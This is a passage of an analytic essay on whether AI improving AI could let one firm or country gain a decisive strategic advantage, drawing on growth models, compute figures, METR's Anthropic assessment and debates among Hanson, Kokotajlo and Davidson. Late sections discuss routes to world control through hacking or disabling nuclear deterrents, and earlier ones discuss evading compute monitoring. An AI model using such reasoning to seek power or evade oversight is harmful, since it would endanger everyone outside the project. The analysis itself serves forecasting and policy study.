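UberTool was meant to grow in secret until it could enter most industries at once. Nobody can hide a gigawatt data centre, and Epoch AI estimates developers' compute partly from the power capacity of such sites. Companies that sell shares also have to describe their plans. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes using AI to improve AI as the core of its business in its prospectus, and says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

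But outsiders can count a company's machines without knowing what they are used for. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how it divides its compute, because the public could not otherwise see them. No outsider would notice if a company used a few days of its machines' time to train a much better model.

Kaplan's disclosure also makes small projects harder to detect. By the same formula, about 40,000 to 90,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in three months. That is 2% to 5% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. backslashN worries that proposed international agreements depend on monitoring every cluster large enough to train dangerous models, and that there may now be too many to monitor. Hidden projects would make AI development harder to police, but they would also make it harder for any one project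 to remain the sole leader.

### Marx and the AI industry

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson compares the fear that a few AI companies will end up owning everything to Marx and Engels's failed prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. People who believed that prediction also feared that big firms would fix prices and corrupt governments. They greatly overestimated how large an efficient firm would be, and Hanson thinks people who worry about AI are repeating the mistake.

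OpenAI and Anthropic buy computing capacity, their most expensive input, instead of building it themselves. This is what Hanson's reasoning about firms implies, because computing capacity is easy to describe in a contract. They develop their own training methods because nobody can write a good contract for a discovery that hasn't been made yet. This division may be changing, however. Both companies are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute, and Google already designs chips, runs data centres and trains models itself.

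AI also has economies of scale that most industries lack. A company pays for research once, however many people use the result. OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute in 2024 comes to $5 for each of its roughly one billion users. A rival that spent as much but had 10 million users would have to recover $500 from each. The overall advantage is smaller than this, because a company also needs more chips to serve more customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers.

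So far the market falls between a monopoly and the crowded industry that Hanson imagined. The five developers in the table are about as concentrated as 4.5 equal-sized firms, by a measure economists often use (1 divided by the sum of the squares of the firms' shares). The monopoly prediction has failed for the economy as a whole, but several industries, such as large passenger aircraft, have settled to two or three firms. Hanson's comparison is therefore a good reason to doubt that one AI company will absorb the rest, but a weak reason to expect dozens of them.

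Concentrated computing power may weaken the argument. Large firms become inefficient partly because managers struggle to supervise and coordinate thousands of people with aims of their own. If a company can expand by running more copies of a model, and the copies do as the company intends, the old limits on size may not apply. Hanson complains that people in AI safety too readily assume that past patterns of business won't hold for AI. He has a point, but this pattern depends on the nature of human employees.

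Hanson also argues that anyone who fears big AI firms should first remove the policies that favour big technology firms in general. His examples are patent pools, the fixed cost of complying with regulations, and taxes and rules that apply to trade between firms but not within them. Changing these policies would help a little, but they can't account for much of the present concentration, which is due more to the price of data centres.

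### One firm, a few firms or one country

A local takeoff in Hanson's sense requires one project to outgrow all the others. At the end of 2025, no company was close to that position in its share of compute. Even OpenAI used only about an eighth as much as the rest of the world combined. The present situation is much closer to control by a few firms, and a merger or an agreement could give one firm control without any new discovery or growth.

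Control by one country is closer still. American companies own at least 71% of the world's AI compute, and the US government has legal authority over all of them. It could order them to share their methods or pool their chips, as it brought together scientists and factories to build the atomic bomb. Hanson did not count national dominance like Britain's in the past as a local takeoff. Leakage between Anthropic and OpenAI does much to keep either company from pulling ahead, but it doesn't narrow a gap between the United States and other countries.

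## Whether AI that improves AI would favour one project

In all of Hanson's comparisons, from farming to Engelbart's software, people did the research. But when AI can do research, each improvement in the software adds to the workforce looking for the next one. The company with the best AI also has the best researchers, so a slight lead might widen by itself.

The argument that using AI to improve AI would favour one project is the strongest reply to Hanson, because it contradicts his premise that the whole field would benefit from this. However, it combines the claim that AI research would speed itself up with the claim that the extra speed would stay inside one company.

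### A workforce that grows with its own output

Economists who study the first claim mostly use a standard model of innovation. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI company gets from a given set of chips, and let R be research effort. The growth rate of A is

growth rate = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers often duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

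With human researchers, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table shows the effect when β = 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses that doubling time as the recent pace for training efficiency.

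| Returns to research | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 87% | 26 months |
| 1 | 100% | 45 months |
| 0.8 | 115% | 91 months |

If returns stay at 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 35 months. Nobody expects this, because computation has physical limits and returns must eventually fall below 1. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use somewhat higher values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times faster about 17 months after AI takes over all the research.

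### Acceleration without concentration

The formula has only one A and no term for rivals, so it can't show who would benefit. Suppose two companies have equal numbers of chips and fully automated research, but one starts with software 50% better than the other's. If neither learns from the other, the returns to research determine how the gap changes. By the time the leader has improved its software through ten doublings, its advantage will have grown from 1.5-fold to 4.3-fold if returns are 1.2. It will be unchanged if returns are 1, and will have shrunk to about 1.1-fold if they are 0.8, because the follower still has easier ideas left to find.

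A project gains on the rest of the world only to the extent that it keeps its improvements to itself. Suppose every improvement leaks immediately. Both companies then work from the same A, so neither is ahead, but at returns of 1.2 progress still accelerates at least as much as before. If each improvement instead reaches the follower after the leader's software has doubled once, the leader's software is never more than twice as good as the follower's, however short the doublings become.

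The larger a company's share of the world's chips, the smaller the software advantage it needs to do as much AI work as the rest of the world combined. With 11% of all AI compute, OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, a company would need software about eight times better than everyone else's. In the example with returns of 1.2 and no leaks, the leader's advantage over its rival reaches eightfold after 13 doublings, or about 29 months. Rivals have recently matched new capabilities within a few months, so secrecy would have to become far more effective for a leader to build that advantage.

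But the 29 months depend on the first doubling taking 4.5 months, which is the pace with mostly human researchers. If fully automating research immediately made it ten times faster, the same 13 doublings would take less than three months, and rivals might not have time to copy anything. The size of that initial speedup therefore matters as much for concentration as whether the returns are above 1.

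AI could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a company's workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate around 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what takes a person a day. That implies the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. However, several companies have similar amounts of compute, so any of them could make the same jump once its AI was good enough. The danger is that the first to do so could pull ahead before the second follows.

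### Estimates of the returns

The most cited evidence against runaway progress is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared the growth of research effort with the growth of its results, in fields from farming to drugs. Doubling the density of computer chips about every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

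In the model, chip research has high returns even though it has required much more effort over time. When growth is steady, the returns to research equal the number of times output doubles for each doubling of effort. Over four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while effort doubled about four times, so the returns were about 5. For the American economy as a whole, the study found that research effort had to double every 13 years to sustain steady growth. At that growth rate, productivity takes several decades to double, so the returns are well below 1. Ideas can therefore get harder to find in every field while returns in some fields remain high enough for an explosion.

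Researchers have made several estimates for AI software. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues used the history of computer chess programs. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared progress with research effort in several areas of software for Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. That same year, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied language models and computer vision, measuring research effort by how many people had published papers in each field. Davidson and Houlden used computer vision in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects these results and adds his own, based mainly on how quickly the cost of running an AI with a given score on science questions has fallen.

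| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running and training AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |

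Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, so each doubling of effort has produced barely more than one doubling of efficiency.

The estimates could be too high or too low. Most leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise the estimated returns. Counting only authors in one field misses people in neighbouring fields who contributed to it. The largest known problem probably biases the estimates upwards, because AI companies greatly increased their compute during the same years and some gains credited to researchers would not have happened without the extra compute.

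Tadepalli's earlier formula for Anthropic's research, which has exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute, roughly indicates the size of this bias. If compute grew at least as fast as labour, the returns to labour alone are at most 55% of the measured value. The estimate for language models then falls from 1.89 to at most about 1.04, and all the other central values fall below 1. The exponents are too uncertain to settle the question, but the adjustment is large enough to change the predicted outcome from an explosion to a slowdown.

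### Tasks that still need people

An AI may do most research tasks but still leave some to people. In a 2019 paper on AI and economic growth, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated production as a set of tasks that all have to be done. The more productive the automated tasks become, the more the remaining ones limit total output, much as the unautomated tenth of research did in Häggström's example. The paper therefore emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

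Tadepalli applies the same idea to AI research and reaches a less demanding condition for an explosion. In his model, people always keep some of the work, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks quickly enough. AI has to improve in two ways at once. Its capability, which he defines as the share of tasks it can do at all, has to grow because the tasks left to people would otherwise limit progress. It also has to become more efficient, so that there is more AI labour for the automated tasks instead of the same amount spread over more of them.

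He measures capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. He uses the time METR's tasks take skilled people to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more compute. These figures put the returns for capability at 3.45, well above 1, although the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck because its returns are 1.07.

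When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress affected the result more than any other single input. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

His model assumes that task length is a good measure of difficulty, but some short tasks may be hard to automate, such as choosing which of ten promising ideas should get a month of the company's compute.

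### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Those 20 million AI researchers would all compete for the same chips to run experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is zero, research needs thinking and compute in fixed proportions, like drivers and cars, so extra researchers without extra chips add nothing. If it is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for almost any shortage of experiments.

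Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from AI companies' research compute and wages. In their main model, the two were strong substitutes, so a software explosion could proceed on existing chips. When they instead assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the same data gave an elasticity of about zero, which supports the opposite conclusion.

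Both assumptions have some support. Some improvements are visible only at large scale, as the transformer's growing advantage over older designs shows. But researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI researchers might learn to do this better. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given experiment, but also let a company train a better model with its largest run. An experiment at a fixed fraction of that run therefore needs as much compute as before.

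Training time is a further constraint. A leading training run can last three months or more, and even a million researchers can't complete it immediately. They can keep improving a model after its main training, which is faster, but nobody knows how much improvement that can produce. Long runs also give rivals time to learn what the leader has discovered.

Coordination may be scarce too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the ability to divide up the work and combine the results. Companies have usually learned to organise larger teams about as fast as they could hire them, but they might not if the workforce grew a thousandfold in a year. Anthropic's teams of agents are an early attempt to solve this problem.

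If experiments are the bottleneck, companies with many chips keep their advantage over small ones, but the leader's better AI researchers give it less of an edge over an equally large rival. If the bottleneck is coordination instead, the leader's edge over that rival might last longer, because a method of running a million agents as one laboratory could exist mostly in the company's internal software and habits, which would be harder to copy than a published algorithm.

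### Automating research or automating the economy

Improving software is only one way AI could speed up its own development. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model for Open Philanthropy also includes research on chips, rising investment and partial automation. In the model, AI takes over some tasks, which raises output and speeds up research, leading to more compute and better AI. Davidson gave about even odds that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it in less than three years.

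*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson's 2025 paper with Houlden, leaves out hardware to model software in more detail. It adds an initial speed-up from automating research and an upper limit on how efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden thought there was about a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

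Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI before founding the company Mechanize, think this focus on research is mistaken. They expect AI to transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs everywhere, from accounting to construction. They argue that better algorithms have depended on growing compute, which depends on factories, power stations and customers. Calling the result an intelligence explosion would be like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, because railways, banks, new farming methods and much else had to develop alongside engines.

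If a takeoff depends on automating physical work, it is much less likely to be local, though growth could still be extraordinarily fast. A company can keep an algorithm to itself, but it can't secretly automate the world's mines and building sites, and the firms that own them would take part of the gain.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects the two views. In its model, advances in one research field make other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Both loops can help offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so together they could produce explosive growth even if neither could alone. The second loop runs through the rest of the economy, so a secretive project would benefit less from it.

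An explosion in AI research might also produce AI with a narrower range of abilities than the original takeoff story requires. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the common inference that AI with superhuman abilities in every field would arrive soon after companies automate AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An automated laboratory could have this problem if it improved its models by raising their test scores. The models would improve rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, but their ability to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty might lag far behind.

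Chan and colleagues see data as a similar limit. Biology may require slow and expensive experiments, whereas AI research is among the easier fields to check, since researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss. The loop of AI improving AI could therefore run quickly without making the system good at everything.

This revives part of Hanson's view of the mind as accumulated detail. If each field needs its own data and feedback, a project would have to deal with thousands of hospitals, factories and laboratories to become better than the rest of the world at everything. Reed's objection is weaker against a project that needs only a few abilities. A company far ahead in AI research might also be far ahead in programming and hacking, which rely on much the same skills and give similarly quick feedback.

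### AI's present share of the work

AI already does a substantial part of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. AI took over much of the coding first. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

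Claude's research judgement has also improved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of how well Claude decides what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision. The share in March had been 1%, according to Chan and colleagues. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic's staff sorted this work into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time it took. Anthropic's own models then rated how far each category was automated. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check whether the work Claude led was the most decisive or the most routine.

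Even a precise share wouldn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If 26% of the work took no time and people moved to the remaining 74%, research would go about 35% faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. To measure the returns to research, outsiders would also need to know how much progress each increase in effort produced, and how the company divided its compute between AI researchers and their experiments.

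The amount of extra code is an even less reliable guide. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that faster coding may do little to speed up research if other work is a strict bottleneck, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

In the spring, Anthropic itself thought the effect on progress was modest. It had reported that its new Mythos model made staff about four times as productive, but estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed that estimate. It guessed that making researchers work five times as fast would be enough, and put the figure implied by another group's forecasting model at about eight.

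Redwood's range looks more plausible. If half of AI progress comes from software and half from more compute, doubling the total requires tripling the software half. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour, that takes about seven times as much research labour, not forty.

The best outside evidence came in November. METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though neither 1.3 nor 3 times as fast would have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

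The main measurement was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from every developer reduced the figure to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. Both explanations concern measurement, so the difference does not necessarily mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead of other developers.

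Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI is even better at doing so, less than a year away. The finding is important, but a twofold speed-up is a weak test for bottlenecks that would appear only at tenfold. People can review twice as many experiments by working differently, but not a hundred times as many.

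These numbers don't show whether Anthropic is gaining on its rivals, because that depends on how much AI speeds up the rivals too. If AI makes Anthropic 1.8 times as fast and doesn't help anyone else, Anthropic gains about ten months of progress at the old pace on each rival every year, but it gains nothing on OpenAI and Google if their own models help them as much. Chan and colleagues quote both companies as using AI in nearly all of their technical work. Smaller developers can rent the public versions of these models, so they get some of the speedup too. If a company kept its best AI model for research to itself, its competitors would have only what they could build or buy elsewhere.

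Most of the evidence that would show how much of a company's progress stays inside it is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers." It evidently believes it knows things that its rivals don't know and could quickly use. To tell whether Anthropic is pulling ahead, outsiders would need the same measurements from OpenAI and Google, taken on the same dates, and a record of how long each internal improvement took to appear elsewhere.

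## When a lead of a few months could become decisive

Rivals have recently matched the leading AI companies' advances within a few months. That is a modest lead at the present pace. But if research sped up enough, so much progress could happen in those months that one company or country would be far ahead of all the others, even if progress stayed smooth and nobody made a great discovery.

Such a lead would matter most if it gave the leader a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used this term for advantages sufficient for the leader "to achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes it as the ability to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily.

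A project could gain a decisive advantage without a local takeoff, since the right weapon might let it dominate the world while producing only a small part of the world's output. According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the rivals at the time. A technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it. The United States and Russia could each destroy much of the world with nuclear weapons, but neither can rule it.

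### What a lag is worth

If capability doubles every T months and a rival is L months behind, the leader is ahead of that rival by a factor of

2^(L/T)

| Doubling time | One month behind | Three months behind | Six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.004 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 1 year | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3.6 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 1 week | 20 | 8,000 | 67 million |

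The first row is the recent pace of the world economy. The third is METR's latest estimate for AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The last two rows match the range that Hanson forecast for the economy after its next great shift, so under his own forecast a short lag could matter a great deal.

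The table's most important assumption is that the lag stays fixed in calendar time. If rivals learned to copy faster as the leader sped up, a lag of three months at METR's pace would shrink to about six days once capability doubled every week, and the leader would still be ahead by a factor of only 1.8. The table also assumes that growth stays this fast throughout the lag. Software might conceivably double thirteen times in three months, but nobody could build data centres or factories that fast.

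### Longer tasks and greater power

METR's trend tracks a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, which is much narrower than power. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure after timing people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. The longest horizon METR now reports for a public model is 27 hours, and a model three months behind on the trend would have a horizon of about 15 hours. That model would still complete some longer tasks, and its user could make others easier by splitting them in two.

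Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks an AI can complete don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

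The doubling time seems fairly reliable for the tasks METR uses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The individual horizons were less certain, and a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. That is more than the gap between two models three months apart, but an error that affected both equally would leave their ratio unchanged.

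The trend may be a poor guide to other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR has also tried tasks that depend more on judgement. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

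Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. If so, "8,000 times as capable" has no clear meaning. The formula makes more sense for things people can count, such as economic output or the number of AI workers a company can run. Even then, the outcome of a conflict may depend on something else. A small gain in reliability could let the leader break into networks its rivals can't, while a huge lead in mathematics might give it no power over anyone.

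### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. He started from Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that even then there was at least a 30% chance that a single project could take over the world if it chose to.

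He first claimed that, several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, he imagined sending all of Germany in 1939 back to 1910. If history ran 10 times faster, a project with a three-year lead could have the equivalent of a 30-year advantage. If it ran 100 times faster, the project would need a lead of only about four months.

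He then explained how a project might get that far ahead. Each project can publish an innovation or keep it secret, and can use its own secrets and everything others publish. The project with the most secrets is ahead of every other, even if the others together discover far more. If he is right, the leader only needs to keep more useful secrets than any single rival, rather than out-innovate the rest of the world, as Hanson had argued it must. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because they would still depend on people and institutions working at human speed. Rich investors or a government could support the project for years while it sold nothing.

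In a later review of his own essay, Kokotajlo reported a flaw in a key argument and recommended leaving the essay out of a book of the year's best LessWrong posts. He had assumed that leads would last about as long in the faster world as they do now. But whatever speeds up the leader may also speed up its followers. A follower that is twelve innovations behind and makes one a month needs a year to reach the leader's present position, but only about five weeks if both become ten times as fast. The leader is still twelve innovations ahead, so the speed-up has not increased its advantage.

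The correction weakens the argument without refuting it, because the lag shrinks only if the followers speed up too. If each project speeds up only through its own discoveries, the follower accelerates just as the leader did, some months later, so the lag stays the same in calendar time while the gap in capability grows. Rivals share in much of the leader's acceleration if they can rent its models, but they may not if the leader keeps its best models to itself.

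Some causes of delay would also shrink more than others. Suppose today's three-month lag consists of two months of research and one month of waiting for chips and new staff. If research becomes ten times as fast and the waiting doesn't change, the lag falls to about five weeks. If capability also doubles ten times as fast as on METR's trend, the leader will be ahead by a factor of 10, compared with 1.8 today and 320 if the lag stayed at three months. The leader may also have to wait for chips, which would slow its growth and reduce the gap further.

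Other objections concern the comparison with history. One reader thought that tanks from 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910 because Europe could not have supplied enough. Another noted that Kokotajlo had taken his 30 years from the largest countries, which were already close to the size of the rest of the world. A project with a budget of $1 billion a year has about a hundred-thousandth of the world's resources and would first have to double about 17 times relative to everyone else to reach a similar size.

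Kokotajlo answered that income is a bad measure of how close somebody is to taking over. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico, his expedition had less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income, yet he ruled it within three years. Francisco Pizarro soon did something similar in Peru. These conquests show that a small force can seize an empire without first building a larger economy. But both men had help from many local allies and from diseases to which the Spanish were largely immune, so their success doesn't show what technology alone could do.

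Christiano objected, much as Hanson had, that a project which sells nothing has less money for research and should fall behind. Kokotajlo thought this was true only in the long run, but the long run might be short in a fast-growing economy. Investors who could afford the leading project one year might be relatively poor a few years later. A company could avoid this problem by selling access to its AI while keeping how it works secret, as AI companies already do.

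### One country against the rest

A country would start much closer to parity than a company. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anybody. He assumes that AI and robots eventually do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

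Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is the country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. If one economy starts twice as large as another, it will have grown 100-fold before the smaller one has quite doubled. A lead of two to one thus becomes a lead of about 100 to one. Under ordinary exponential growth at the same rate, it would have stayed at two to one. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, and the result depends on growth accelerating in this way, which most economists don't expect.

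The formula also treats each country as if it developed alone. Countries that trade grow together, so the leader would have to start with more than half of world output to outgrow a bloc of all the others. The United States has about a quarter, although it and its allies together already produce more than half. Davidson also notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar relative gain would raise America's share to about 70%.

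No country makes everything it needs, and leaving world trade would at first be very expensive. American chip production, for example, depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson thinks a country might accept the initial loss if its economy were doubling so quickly that it could recover within weeks.

Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by advising German firms on how to build better robots. Those robots would then be in Germany, where they could build more. To prevent this, the United States would have to block many profitable sales and guard its discoveries far more closely than countries usually do. Davidson tentatively concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with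 a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that keeps advanced AI from authoritarian countries.

A country with a lead might use it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could keep its advantage permanently, even after others had copied its technology.

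A single company trying to outgrow the rest of the world would be limited mainly by how fast it could add machines and buildings. Davidson imagines a company that gains a temporary monopoly on advanced AI and acquires $1 trillion of this physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would overtake the world in nine months. If it doubled every year, as Davidson had estimated for the period just after AI matches people at mental work, overtaking the world would take almost nine years. The monopoly would probably end long before that. He later added that AI might be much more capable by then, which would make faster doublings more plausible. He considers the scenario unlikely but "strikingly plausible".

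### What rivals could do in the meantime

Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention. Hanson raised that possibility in 2008, suggesting that if an AI became visible halfway through a two-year takeoff, the world might have time to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that a project might stay secure for that long. In the same discussion, Hanson warned that many people would regard an attempt to build a world-ruling AI as an act of war against them, however kind its intended values were.

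Rivals need a project's methods to copy it, but to stop it they only need to know that it exists and is dangerous. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four years longer to build its own bomb. AI companies can't hide their largest data centres, so Hanson's point about visibility is stronger now than it was in 2008. They can still hide much of what happens inside, as Anthropic did when it removed most of the evidence behind METR's findings.

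Even a visible danger may not produce a quick response. If a government takes three months to decide what to do about a project that doubles its capability every week, the project will be about 8,000 times as capable by the time the government decides.

Rivals could also steal the leader's work. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, so they would matter less if technology advanced much faster. But thieves who got into the right computer could copy a finished model very quickly. They would then need enough chips to run it, and might need time to learn to use it well.

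An alliance of followers could pool its research, but Kokotajlo doubted that it could keep its discoveries from the leader. The alliance would have to protect secrets held by many companies rather than just one, as the leader would. Christiano thought the alliance could look like the ordinary world economy, whose members trade with one another and charge the leader for what it uses. That would work only if the leader needed to buy from them.

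Governments could tax a company, regulate it or take it over. Christiano, commenting on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its property seized by force than to steal the world's resources without serious consequences. AI seemed to him better suited to production than to war, which also needs soldiers and expensive equipment. He made an exception for a rapid, unexpected jump in capability. His argument is much weaker for a great power than for a private company, because no higher authority can seize a great power's property.

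Another country might have to use force instead, and the expectation of a decisive advantage could cause a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that countries have an incentive to attack before an adversary builds such a system, especially if the adversary can't convincingly promise not to use it against them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) connects this with the view, going back to the Greek historian Thucydides, that uneven growth leads to war by shifting the balance of power.

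### From a lead to control

To be decisive, a lead has to last long enough for the leader to turn it into useful power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that after a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*, he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, in which the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000.

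The Gulf War shows that fairly ordinary technological advantages can win battles with few losses. But the coalition also had a large army already equipped with better weapons, while a company with only a better AI would still have to manufacture them. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its government stayed in power after its defeat. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage even against nuclear deterrents. To have that advantage, the leader in AI would have to find and disable nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons, or stop them in flight, and be confident enough of success to try.

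Hacking is probably the fastest way for the leader to turn better AI into power, because it requires no new factories. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of a domain where an intelligence explosion could make a state's modest lead decisive. But access to other countries' computers would give the leader control over those countries only if the leader could use it to disable their weapons or force their governments to obey before they could disconnect or repair the computers.

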